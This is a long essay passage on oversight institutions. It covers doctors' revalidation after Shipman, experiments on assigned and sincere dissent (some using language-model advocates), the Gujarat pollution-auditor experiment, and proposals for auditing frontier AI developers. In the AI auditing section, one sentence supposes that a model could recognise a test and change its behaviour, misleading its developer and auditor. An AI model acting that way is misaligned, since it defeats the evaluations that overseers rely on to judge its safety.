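Disciplinary systems mostly act only after something has gone wrong. Since December 2012, Britain has also required doctors to renew their licences every five years, a process called revalidation. The GMC had begun planning it before Shipman's conviction in 2000, but the inquiry into his murders changed the plans. The inquiry's chair, Janet Smith, criticised an early version in 2004 because almost any doctor who took part in appraisals would have passed.

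Under the present system, doctors collect evidence such as training records, reviews of their own work, complaints, and questionnaires from patients and colleagues. Every year they discuss it with an appraiser, who is normally another doctor. A senior doctor known as the responsible officer, usually at the doctor's main employer, then advises the GMC to renew the licence or put off the decision, or reports that the doctor has not taken part. The responsible officer cannot fail a doctor for poor work, and serious concerns go to the disciplinary system.

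Keith Pearson reviewed the scheme for the GMC in 2017. He found that it had made regular appraisal normal across the health service, and he asked for less paperwork and better use of patients' opinions. UMbRELLA, a university research group commissioned by the GMC, surveyed more than 26,000 doctors and published its final report in 2018. About four in ten doctors said they had changed something about how they worked or learned because of their latest appraisal. These changes were self-reported, and neither evaluation showed that patients had become safer.

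Shipman might well have passed revalidation. Many of his patients liked him, and he could have given his appraiser plenty of favourable questionnaires. A check of his drug records would have been more likely to expose him, because he was stockpiling diamorphine (medical heroin) prescribed for other patients. The GMC had known since 1976 that he had forged prescriptions for another opioid, pethidine, to feed his own addiction, and had let him keep practising with a warning. The clearest sign was the number of his patients who died. The local register office recorded every death, but nobody routinely compared his figures with those of other doctors.

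## Experiments on assigned and sincere dissent, 1990 to today

The official opponent at Michael LaPaglia's hearing barely opposed him. The Church's devil's advocate was a more determined opponent, and researchers borrowed the name for a technique in which one person is told to criticise whatever the group favours. For about fifty years, they have been testing whether this improves decisions.

### Assigned criticism compared with none

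The early experiments mostly compared people who heard an assigned critic, or devil's advocate, with people who heard none. Charles Schwenk combined their results in a 1990 meta-analysis. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), he found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments.

In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (1989), Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner had middle managers make a series of strategic decisions. Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that sought consensus, and their members reconsidered more of their own assumptions but were less willing to accept the group's decisions. Groups whose critic also had to offer a rival plan did no better than groups with an ordinary devil's advocate.

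Other researchers used a "hidden profile", a puzzle in which each member of a group holds a clue that nobody else has, so the group can find the best answer only if members pool their clues. Roberto (2012) described one such experiment, later published as *Uncovering hidden profiles*. One member of each experimental group, the advocate, had instructions to question assumptions and encourage the others to think differently. These groups did much better than groups without an advocate. Roberto and his colleagues did not observe what the advocates did, so it is unclear how the advocates helped.

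An assigned critic can also do harm. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994), in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complicated planning task. They had sorted the members by cognitive complexity, roughly how many sides of a problem a person takes into account. Among the groups whose members scored low, those with a devil's advocate made worse recommendations than the others and shared the talking less equally.

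Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counted 52 studies of structured conflict techniques since 1969. The experimental results favoured the devil's advocate, but most participants were students, and none of the experimental groups had a real leader whom a critic might annoy.

### Nemeth's two experiments

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, doubted that someone assigned to disagree could have the same effect as someone who sincerely disagreed. She began her first study in 1998 and describes it in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions*. Four people sat at a table, separated by partitions, and appeared to discuss by computer how much an injured person should receive for pain and suffering, but the experimenters had written all the messages in advance. Every participant favoured less than $150,000 and saw two others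 agree.

For some participants, the remaining member agreed too. For others, that member argued for a much larger sum, using the same arguments whether the opinion was sincere or the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced sincere dissent had the most thoughts of their own and weighed both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate thought of more reasons for their original position.

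The second study, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds. The dissenter was always an accomplice of the experimenters, typing from the same script. The other members did not know the first advocate's real opinion, but they knew that the second disagreed with the position she argued and that the third agreed with it. The sincere dissenter led people to propose more solutions, and more creative ones, while none of the three advocates made a significant difference.

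The third advocate and the sincere dissenter held the same belief and used the same words, and everyone knew what they believed. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked the advocate to argue. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone who is playing a role, since they cannot hope to change that person's mind.

Fixing the script let the experimenters isolate the effect of the request, but it also removed the main thing an official opponent might contribute, evidence that nobody else had looked for. Neither study measured whether people reached the right answer. No amount of compensation for pain is objectively correct, and creative solutions are of little use to a cardinal judging a candidate for sainthood. Balanced thinking should help him, but these experiments did not test whether it does.

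### Groups that really disagree

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. They asked participants individually which option they preferred, then formed some groups whose members agreed and others whose members did not. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. Groups with a favourite option tend to look for information that supports it. Real disagreement prevented this better than an assigned advocate did, and members' confidence in their choice helped explain the difference.

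A divided group might do better than a unanimous one only because one of its members is more likely to be right. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues tested this possibility with 135 groups of three in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (2006). Disagreement helped even when nobody had started with the correct answer, though it helped more when somebody had. Groups with a lone dissenter benefited as much as groups in which all three members disagreed. The researchers found that most of the benefit came from more intense discussion.

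An institution cannot order anyone to disagree sincerely. It could, as these experimenters did, ask possible judges for their opinions in private and choose a divided panel, but then whoever chose the panel could influence the verdict. Sometimes, as with many candidates for sainthood, there may be no sincere dissenter to choose.

It may be best to have both sincere and assigned dissent. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups of three repeatedly divide money between two alternatives, to see whether they would keep backing a losing one. This tendency was weaker in groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. Perhaps the assigned role gave members who already had doubts an opening to express them.

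### AI models as devil's advocates

Since 2024, researchers have given the role of devil's advocate to language models, which avoids the social risk a person takes by objecting to colleagues. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, asked 350 people in 120 small groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group also saw predictions from a separate program that was often wrong. The researchers tested four AI advocates. Two argued against the group's initial majority and two against the program. In each pair, one made its criticisms at the start and the other replied throughout the discussion.

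Of the four advocates, only the one that argued against the program and kept replying improved accuracy significantly, by 0.135 standard deviations. This is weak evidence, because even if none of the four worked, the chance that at least one would pass the usual test of significance could be as high as about 19%. The groups with this advocate made the most accurate decisions, but their members gave the lowest ratings to their own performance and teamwork.

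Satisfaction is a risky measure of whether an opponent helps a group. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 48 people worked in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors expected to decide the junior's bonus. When an AI model raised counterarguments, satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89 on a seven-point scale. The tasks had no correct answers to check the decisions against, so the decisions may have been no better. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 96 people in which juniors could also send objections privately to the model, which reworded them and posted them as its own. The juniors took part more but felt less safe and less satisfied.

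The largest improvement came from a model that summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and played devil's advocate when agreement came too quickly. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hidden-profile task about hiring, and the model raised the share of groups that unanimously chose the best candidate from 33% to 57%. Because the model did all three things, the experiment cannot show how much the objections contributed. Members also started with information favouring different candidates, so these groups, like the most successful ones in the 2009 experiment, probably had real disagreement as well as an assigned advocate. By contrast, *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, 2025), a study of 281 groups, found that a model got people to share more information, but neither it nor a human facilitator significantly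 changed the final decision.

Assigning a dissenter can help or hurt groups made up entirely of AI agents. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) told one agent in each group of four to oppose the others. Accuracy rose from 23% to 49% for groups of GPT-4.1 but fell from 89% to 31% for groups of Gemini-2.5-Flash. Newer models may behave differently. On a larger set of tasks, making every agent reveal all its information at the start raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 4% to 93%. These groups had been failing mostly because no agent mentioned the decisive facts, and they could reason about those facts well enough once one did.

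*Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which discussion can overturn a mistaken majority only if agents withhold disagreement less often than a critical rate, *c\** = *γ*/(*γ* + *a*). *γ* is the net rate at which agents correct themselves towards the right answer, and *a* is the rate at which they adopt an answer because someone has stated it. If *γ* is 0.1 and *a* is 0.3, dissenters must stay silent less than a quarter of the time. Telling agents not to withhold dissent made discussion more useful, as the model predicted. That instruction brings out disagreement that already exists, whereas a devil's advocate has to argue a case whether or not anyone believes it.

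These results may not apply to people. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found that AI agents agreed with one another too readily to stand in for a human group. Models may also be too persistent as opponents. *When Roles Fail* (2026) found that one contradictory fact could make a model stop defending a political statement, but models assigned to attack a statement were much less likely to stop when the facts supported it. A judge would then have the same trouble as the cardinals who read Lugari's 95 points about Joan of Arc.

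### From the laboratory to a permanent office

A devil's advocate in a laboratory experiment speaks for a few minutes to people who will probably never meet again, whereas the promoter of the faith in a canonization case had a career, could add witnesses and draft their questions, and was entitled to a written reply. The experiments cover only some of these differences.

| Feature of the office | Nearest experiment | Not tested |
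|---|---|---|
| Long experience | Schweiger and colleagues: decisions improved and took less time as managers gained practice | Whether an opponent grows stale after years in the post |
| Objections in writing | *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*: compared written with videotaped criticism | A right to a written reply |
| Power to demand evidence | Li and colleagues: forced disclosure among AI agents | The same power in human hands |
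| Duty to oppose everyone | Nemeth and colleagues: knowing the advocate's real opinion made no difference | How judges treat an opponent's hundredth case |
| Objections to someone else's file | Chiang and colleagues: arguing against outside advice helped, arguing against the majority did not | Judges who must give a formal verdict |
| A career that depends on superiors | None; the juniors in Lee and colleagues risked only a small bonus | Whether ambition makes an opponent bolder or more timid |

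The power to demand evidence is probably the most important gap. An opponent who produces a new document gives the judges information they can check without deciding whether the opponent is sincere. Nemeth's objection to role-playing therefore applies best to an official who can only comment on a finished file.

A book extract in *Business Standard* argues that an assigned advocate has little to gain from pressing hard and often doesn't. A promoter of the faith had more reason to press, because cardinals would read his objections in print, but his dependence on the pope could also give him a reason to hold back.

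Nemeth herself has praised a more demanding kind of assigned criticism. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she describes an investment firm that, after choosing a stock, has someone spend several days writing a memo on why the choice is wrong and then defend the memo under questioning. She calls this "like a clone of authentic dissent". A promoter's work was much closer to this memo than to ten minutes of role-play. But her example comes from one firm, and she gives no comparison to show that the practice improved its investments.

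Nemeth's second experiment also raises a doubt about Gray's proposal for canonization, under which a relator would make only objections he believed. The advocate whom everyone knew to be sincere did no better than the others, because she was still arguing on request. But Gray's relator could choose to make no objection, and neither of her experiments gave an advocate that choice.

A permanent opponent may also affect a case before raising any objection. A postulator who expects printed objections to every gap in the evidence has a reason to fill the gaps first, or to drop a hopeless candidate. An experiment that gives every group the same prepared materials cannot detect this effect. The history of canonization also does not settle whether it occurs, because the rise in beatifications began while the promoter still had to object to every cause.

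Counting correct decisions is also a poor way to measure an opponent's value when few claimants are genuine. In the earlier example, with 50 genuine claimants among 1,000, a judge whom the objections persuaded to refuse everyone would be right 95% of the time, against 90% for the original test, but he would refuse all 50 genuine claimants. A licensing board with hundreds of cases a year could learn more by assigning an opponent to a random half of them and including some invented files, both sound and unsound, whose correct verdicts it already knew.

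## Auditors chosen and paid by those they audit, 1996 to today

An auditor is a private examiner who reports to outsiders on a company's accounts, products or pollution. The company usually chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement called auditee-pays, and can hire a different one next time. London's censors and the Vatican also took money from the people they examined or their sponsors, but neither Thomas Bonham nor a postulator could choose who examined the case: Bonham faced the censors, and the postulator faced the promoter of the faith. In 2009 and 2010, researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat put a random half of real audits under new rules, then independently checked the auditors' answers.

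### When honesty pays

Suppose an auditor cares only about money. A false report that pleases the client brings a gain, *G*, such as next year's fee. If someone discovers that it is false, the auditor suffers a loss, *L*, such as a fine or the end of the business. If the chance of discovery is *p*, the auditor does better to tell the truth when

*p* × *L* > *G*

If a report has a 20% chance of being independently back-checked, deterring an auditor from falsifying it requires a potential loss of more than five times the gain. For a false report worth $1,000 to the auditor, the fine must be more than $5,000.

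This assumes that a back-check always exposes a false report. If it does so only half the time, because the true figure might have changed between the report and the back-check, the chance of discovery is 10% and the loss must exceed ten times the gain.

Habitual liars are harder to deter if the worst penalty is losing their certification. They can lose it only once, so after the first few lies, another adds very little risk. An auditor who lies for fifteen clients gains fifteen times as much as one who lies for a single client, but the chance of at least one back-check rises only from 20% to 96%. To deter the auditor with fifteen clients, the loss must be about 15.5 times the gain from each false report.

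### Mortgage bonds and breast implants

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that bundled mortgages and other debts into bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated those bonds. The agencies gave top grades to many bonds that soon failed. They also relied on optimistic models of the housing market, so the failures alone don't prove that the fees influenced the ratings.

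*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies with better evidence. Griffin and Tang found that, at one rating agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged bundled debts more accurately than the more business-minded team that issued the ratings. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake, which is hard to explain as honest error.

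In 2008 Andrew Cuomo, New York's attorney general, got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge in advance. An agency could then give a poor grade without losing that fee, but the issuer could still take its next bond to another agency.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants. European rules let medical device makers choose and pay a private certifier, and PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which certified its quality system from 1997. PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and PIP's staff hid the evidence beforehand. French government inspectors exposed the fraud in 2010, after about 300,000 women had received PIP implants.

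TÜV Rheinland said that PIP had deceived it, and a French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud. The case is therefore stronger evidence against announcing visits in advance than against having companies pay their own auditors, although an auditor whom clients can replace has little reason to visit unannounced. The European Union's 2017 regulation on medical devices requires at least one unannounced visit every five years.

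### Gujarat's safeguards on paper

In 1995 farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for failing to stop the dumping of industrial waste and sewage into the Kharicut irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). 3ie funds evaluations of development policy and supported the later experiment. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with a high potential to pollute to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor would visit in three seasons, measure air and water pollution, and report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which regulated some 20,000 plants.

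The scheme looked strict. Each audit team had to have four technically qualified members and get recertified every two years. A team could audit at most fifteen plants a year, and an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification, and its reports on other plants could become void.

These penalties made *L* large, but *p* was close to zero because hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. The three-year limit did little to reduce *G* because a plant that had to change auditors still chose the next one, so a reputation for leniency still helped auditors win clients.

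The prices were also suspiciously low. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a full audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in their sample, cost about 40,000 rupees (roughly $800). Plants reported paying 24,000 on average, and both auditors and plants said in interviews that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000. Many auditors would have lost money at those prices if they had taken all the samples, so they presumably skipped some. The Board thought the reports too inaccurate to use. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished, partly because the Board never acted on them.

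### The experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the Board on all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly assigned 233 plants to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | A random draw by the researchers |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
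| Fee | Negotiable, 24,000 rupees on average | 45,000 rupees for every audit in the first year |
| Back-checks | None that auditors expected | Unannounced, for a random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of 35,000 to 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy |

Engineering colleges did the back-checks. They were certified to audit a different class of plant, so they were not competing for this work. They measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. Near the end of the second year, they also visited a sample of plants under the old rules, whose auditors had no warning, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements in both groups.

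Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, and they put 73% of all plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The back-checks found only 19% in that band and 59% above the limit. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, perhaps because it was cheaper for auditors to write down a number just below the limit than to measure.

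Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. Auditors in both groups made appointments, so some plants may have switched on their filters just for the visit, as PIP's staff hid their silicone. That could explain part of the gap between audits and back-checks, but it does not easily explain why so many readings fell just under the limit.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Auditors still reported 39% of plants as just under the particle limit, while the back-checks found 14% there, so some auditors were still making up numbers.

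Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, nine of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit at plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from more honest firms signing up. Comparing these firms' reports directly with the back-checks showed a difference in the same direction, but that sample was smaller and the difference could have been due to chance.

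The psychologist Max Bazerman and his colleagues had argued that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests, however hard they try. The Gujarat auditors could evidently be more accurate when the rules rewarded accuracy. But they spent only about three days a year at each plant, much less than an accountant may spend with a large company.

### Less pollution, mostly from the worst plants

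About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants again. It was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants under the new rules than at those under the old ones. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also raised the estimate, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

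The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. This is probably because moderate polluters had little to fear from an honest report. The Board threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% when it was over ten times the limit.

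Honest reports may have mattered more than extra inspections. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a parallel test in which retired Board staff raised the number of government inspections from about two to four a year. The Board cited more plants for violations, but in a preliminary analysis pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could have been chance. The estimates for the two policies are too imprecise to prove that one reduced pollution more than the other.

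The researchers estimate that the new audit rules cost about $1,300 per plant and that the cleaner air and water were worth $7,300, though they call these figures far from definitive.

### Which of the four changes worked

The random draw, the central fee, the back-checks and the accuracy pay were introduced together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. It is less likely that the higher fee alone led auditors to do the work, because on average it didn't cover the added expense. Doing the measurements properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping them, but the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the old average price.

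The accuracy pay probably helped. When it began in 2010, reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, after falling through the previous year. But every auditor in the new scheme became eligible at once, so something else that changed that year could have caused the rise.

Paying auditors for accuracy also had a practical advantage over decertifying them, because the Board did not have to prove that anyone had lied. The researchers compared each auditor's readings with the back-checks and paid the most accurate half 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000. An auditor with ten plants would lose 175,000 rupees by dropping from the top group to the bottom one.

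Duflo and colleagues think each change depended on the others to work. Without back-checks, an auditor with a guaranteed fee could still accept a bribe. Even with back-checks, auditors chosen by the plants would want a reputation for leniency. Two years was too short to learn whether the engineering colleges would eventually collude with the auditors.

The back-checks worked because a second person could repeat the measurement, for example by taking another sample from the same outlet ten days later. No similar check could have shown whether Cecilia Ferrazzi believed in her visions. The central pool would also be harder to copy because the researchers raised the money for it themselves. A permanent scheme needs a lasting source of funds that the audited companies do not control, a point also made in proposals for paying AI auditors.

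### What Gujarat kept

The Board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but the High Court, which had created the audits, had to agree to any change. The new rules took effect on 23 January 2015, according to 3ie. Software now assigns auditors to plants at random. Plants pay a fixed fee, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network the experimenters belong to.

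In 2019, however, 3ie found that the Board had still not introduced back-checks at the plants. Its officials reviewed the audit reports instead. A former official said the Board had adopted the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suggests the reason may have been a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors.

Gujarat therefore kept the changes that reduce an auditor's gain from pleasing a client and dropped the one that made false reports likely to be caught. A plant can no longer reward a lenient auditor with next year's contract, but it can still offer a bribe, and an auditor who skips the measurements keeps more of the fixed fee. Neither 3ie nor J-PAL reports any test of whether audits became more accurate after 2015, so the 80% fall in false reports is evidence only about the full set of changes.

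Officials in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied the scheme but did not adopt it, and plants there went on certifying their own compliance. A decade after Gujarat's reform, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the national Environment Audit Rules. The rules require auditors to be assigned at random and bar them from checking companies in which they have a financial interest, but leave the fee and the method of payment to later guidelines.

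The Ministry's list of auditors' tasks also includes audits that a company itself assigns. This seems to conflict with random assignment, unless those audits are separate and voluntary. The agency that registers auditors must monitor their performance, but its listed duties do not include repeating some of their measurements. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could damage auditors' credibility. *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, presented mandatory third-party audits as a way to curb illegal mining.

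### Assigned auditors in Italy and South Korea

Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every market they knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. Italy had started to create an exception in 2011, when a law replaced mayors' choice of auditors for their own towns' budgets with a random draw.

The draw reached different towns at different times, so Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, could compare towns that already had it with towns still waiting. The draw broke the connections between auditors and mayors. Towns then ran larger budget surpluses and repaid more debt, mainly because they raised more in tax. Their finances improved most where the risk of capture had been highest.

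It was also larger where the auditors had more expertise. Vannutelli suggests there may be a trade-off, since an auditor the mayor picks may be biased but know the town well, while a stranger may be impartial but miss things. Her evidence is less direct than the evidence from Gujarat because she measured the towns' finances, not the accuracy of the audits.

Under a rule South Korea introduced in 2019, a company chooses the auditor of its accounts for six years, and then the regulator appoints one for the next three. Kim and Kim found that appointed auditors were associated with better financial reporting, which they judged mainly by how much companies smoothed out swings in their profits.

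Korean-language studies of the system have found different effects on audit quality. *주기적 감사인 지정기업과 자유수임 기업의 감사품질 및 지정기간 종료의 효과* compared companies whose auditors were appointed with companies that chose their own, before and after the change, and found that appointment improved audit quality. *주기적 지정제도의 3년간 성과에 관한 연구*, which covers the system's first three years, found that audit quality fell on average and rose only where the previous auditor had served for about six years or more.

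That exception fits Vannutelli's trade-off. A newly appointed auditor has to learn the company's books, which may reduce accuracy more than independence improves it, unless the old auditor had grown too comfortable with the company. Researchers also can't check a company's profits by taking a second sample, as they can with water. They have to infer audit quality from patterns in the accounts, and different measures can lead to different conclusions.

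Korean companies argue that changing auditors is enough, whoever chooses the new one. The Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* reports that one sign of manipulated profits disappeared in 2019, the year before the regulator's appointees took over. The companies say this happened because auditors were about to be replaced. But in Gujarat, a three-year limit had already forced plants to change auditors, and false reports were still common. The comparison is limited, however, because a new accountant inherits the old books and may find a predecessor's mistakes in them, while a new pollution auditor cannot test the water a plant discharged last year.

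## Proposals for auditing AI developers, 2020 to December 2026

AI developers mostly choose their own examiners, as Gujarat's factories did before the experiment there. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims about AI systems still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. This is slightly overstated, because government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models before release, though they need the companies' agreement.

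In April 2020 Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and several dozen co-authors recommended in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* that a task force work out how to conduct and pay for outside audits of AI developers. Two years later, in *Outsider Oversight*, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues compared audits in finance, environmental protection and health. They concluded that audits were unlikely to hold AI developers to account unless the institutions behind them were carefully designed. In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that both their own staff and outsiders would test their models before release. The promise was voluntary, and each company could choose its outside testers.

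### Four levels of assurance

Brundage now runs a nonprofit that promotes audits of AI companies, and he is the lead author of the most detailed design for them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes "frontier AI audits", in which outsiders with deep, secure access to non-public information would check leading developers' safety and security claims and compare their practices with relevant standards. A model counts as frontier if its general capabilities are no more than a year behind the best.

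The auditor would examine the company as well as its models. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which someone tests one part and draws a conclusion about the whole. A model might refuse every request for help with a cyberattack, for example, and still be dangerous because a thief could copy it and train the refusals away. The auditor therefore also has to examine computer security, models the company uses only internally, and how managers decide what to release.

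The proposal grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how sure the auditor can be of the findings. An auditor who spends a week with a finished model can't be as sure as one who spends months inside the company.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides, mostly about one system | The best of current practice, and the recommended minimum |
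| AAL-2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's own statements, with a view of company-wide risks | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, with more claims checked directly | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough direct checking to rule out serious deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An AI company that deliberately hid something, as PIP hid its silicone from TÜV Rheinland, might therefore pass any audit possible today. Even AAL-4 mainly guards against deception by the company. A model that recognised a test and changed its behaviour could mislead both an honest company and its auditor.

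AI systems change so often that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. If changes that could upset a finding came at random, once every four weeks on average, the chance that none had happened would be about 37% four weeks after the audit and 5% after twelve, so an annual report would be unreliable for most of the year. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them fails. Software would monitor the fastest-changing parts continuously, a new release or a serious incident would trigger a review, and auditors would return periodically to examine slower matters such as management and safety culture. This should work well for changes that software can detect, but the developer will usually be the first to know about other changes, and it has a reason to call them minor.

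Several of the safeguards apply to the auditors, who would have to disclose financial ties to the companies. Anyone moving from a company to an auditor, or the reverse, would have to wait before starting work. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Brundage and colleagues regard it as a risk that companies pay for their own audits, and call for urgent work on alternatives.

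Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that has supervised the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. It would be a nonprofit whose standards needed government approval, and it could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. But in Gujarat the threat of decertification had little effect without back-checks, so an auditor of auditors would need to repeat a sample of the tests or pay someone else to. Brundage and colleagues also ask for independent studies of audit quality, funded by AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers.

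Several of the co-authors work for organisations, such as METR and Apollo Research, that already test models and would probably gain work from the plan. They may still be right that it is needed. They point out that cars, aircraft and food already face stricter outside checks than AI does, and that many of those checks began only after a disaster.

### Verifiers licensed by government

Fathom, an advocacy group, has spent two years developing a plan for governments to license private bodies that test AI systems. Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* proposes that a state government set the outcomes it wants, such as an acceptable level of risk, and license several independent verification organizations (IVOs). The IVOs would write technical criteria and test the systems of developers who apply. Developers that pass would get a "gold standard" seal and perhaps some protection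 from lawsuits. A model would lose the seal if it later fell short, and IVOs that did not stay independent of the industry would lose their licences.

But a developer would need only one seal, as a British physician needed only one diploma in 1858. A developer that expected one verifier to refuse it could go to another. As with the thousand claimants, a second chance of approval helps pretenders most. Fathom also wants each state to recognise the standards set in others, so any developer could then use the most lenient verifier in any state. By June 2026 the group had changed its emphasis. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* argues that verification should be compulsory for catastrophic risks, and concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary certification better.

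Two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft law that month with compulsory verification in it. Obernolte and Trahan (2026), in *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, would apply it to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The procedure has five main steps:

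1. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal office, licenses verifiers. Each applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods.
2. A developer hires a licensed verifier within a year of the law's enactment, and again every six months.
3. The verifier gets access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer may impose narrow security rules, but the verifier must report anything that limited the audit.
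4. The verifier sends CAISI its report. Within 30 days the developer sends its own summary, with the verifier's signed opinion on whether the planned repairs are adequate.
5. If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the verifier has seven days to tell CAISI, and the developer then has seven days to respond.

The verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of certain events, such as a cyberattack without human oversight, that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree because they would have to forecast both the risk and the benefits, and the developer has an interest in a high estimate of the benefits.

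The penalties fall mostly on developers that evade the procedure. A developer that refuses access or fails to hire a verifier could owe up to $1 million a day. A bad report carries no set fine, and the developer must describe the repairs it has made, "if any". CAISI's later regulations could require corrective action. If a developer's failure to comply with the procedure creates an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier must report it to the federal attorney general, who can ask a court for an order.

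Verifiers would be almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, because a victim would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Supporters of immunity can fairly say that few firms would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them. But in the previous section's rule for honest auditing, *p* × *L* > *G*, immunity removes much of *L*, the auditor's loss if someone discovers a false report. Most of the remaining loss would come from losing the licence, which CAISI would have to revoke if a verified model turned out not to be safe enough. Suppose a verifier's business is worth $20 million, one client pays it $5 million a year, and only a catastrophe, with a 1% chance of happening, would expose a false report. The expected loss is 1% of $20 million, or $200,000, which is far less than the fee.

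CAISI could raise the chance of discovery by ordering extra audits to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which is the closest the draft comes to a back-check. However, the developer would obtain the extra audit itself, and the draft doesn't require a different verifier or an unannounced visit.

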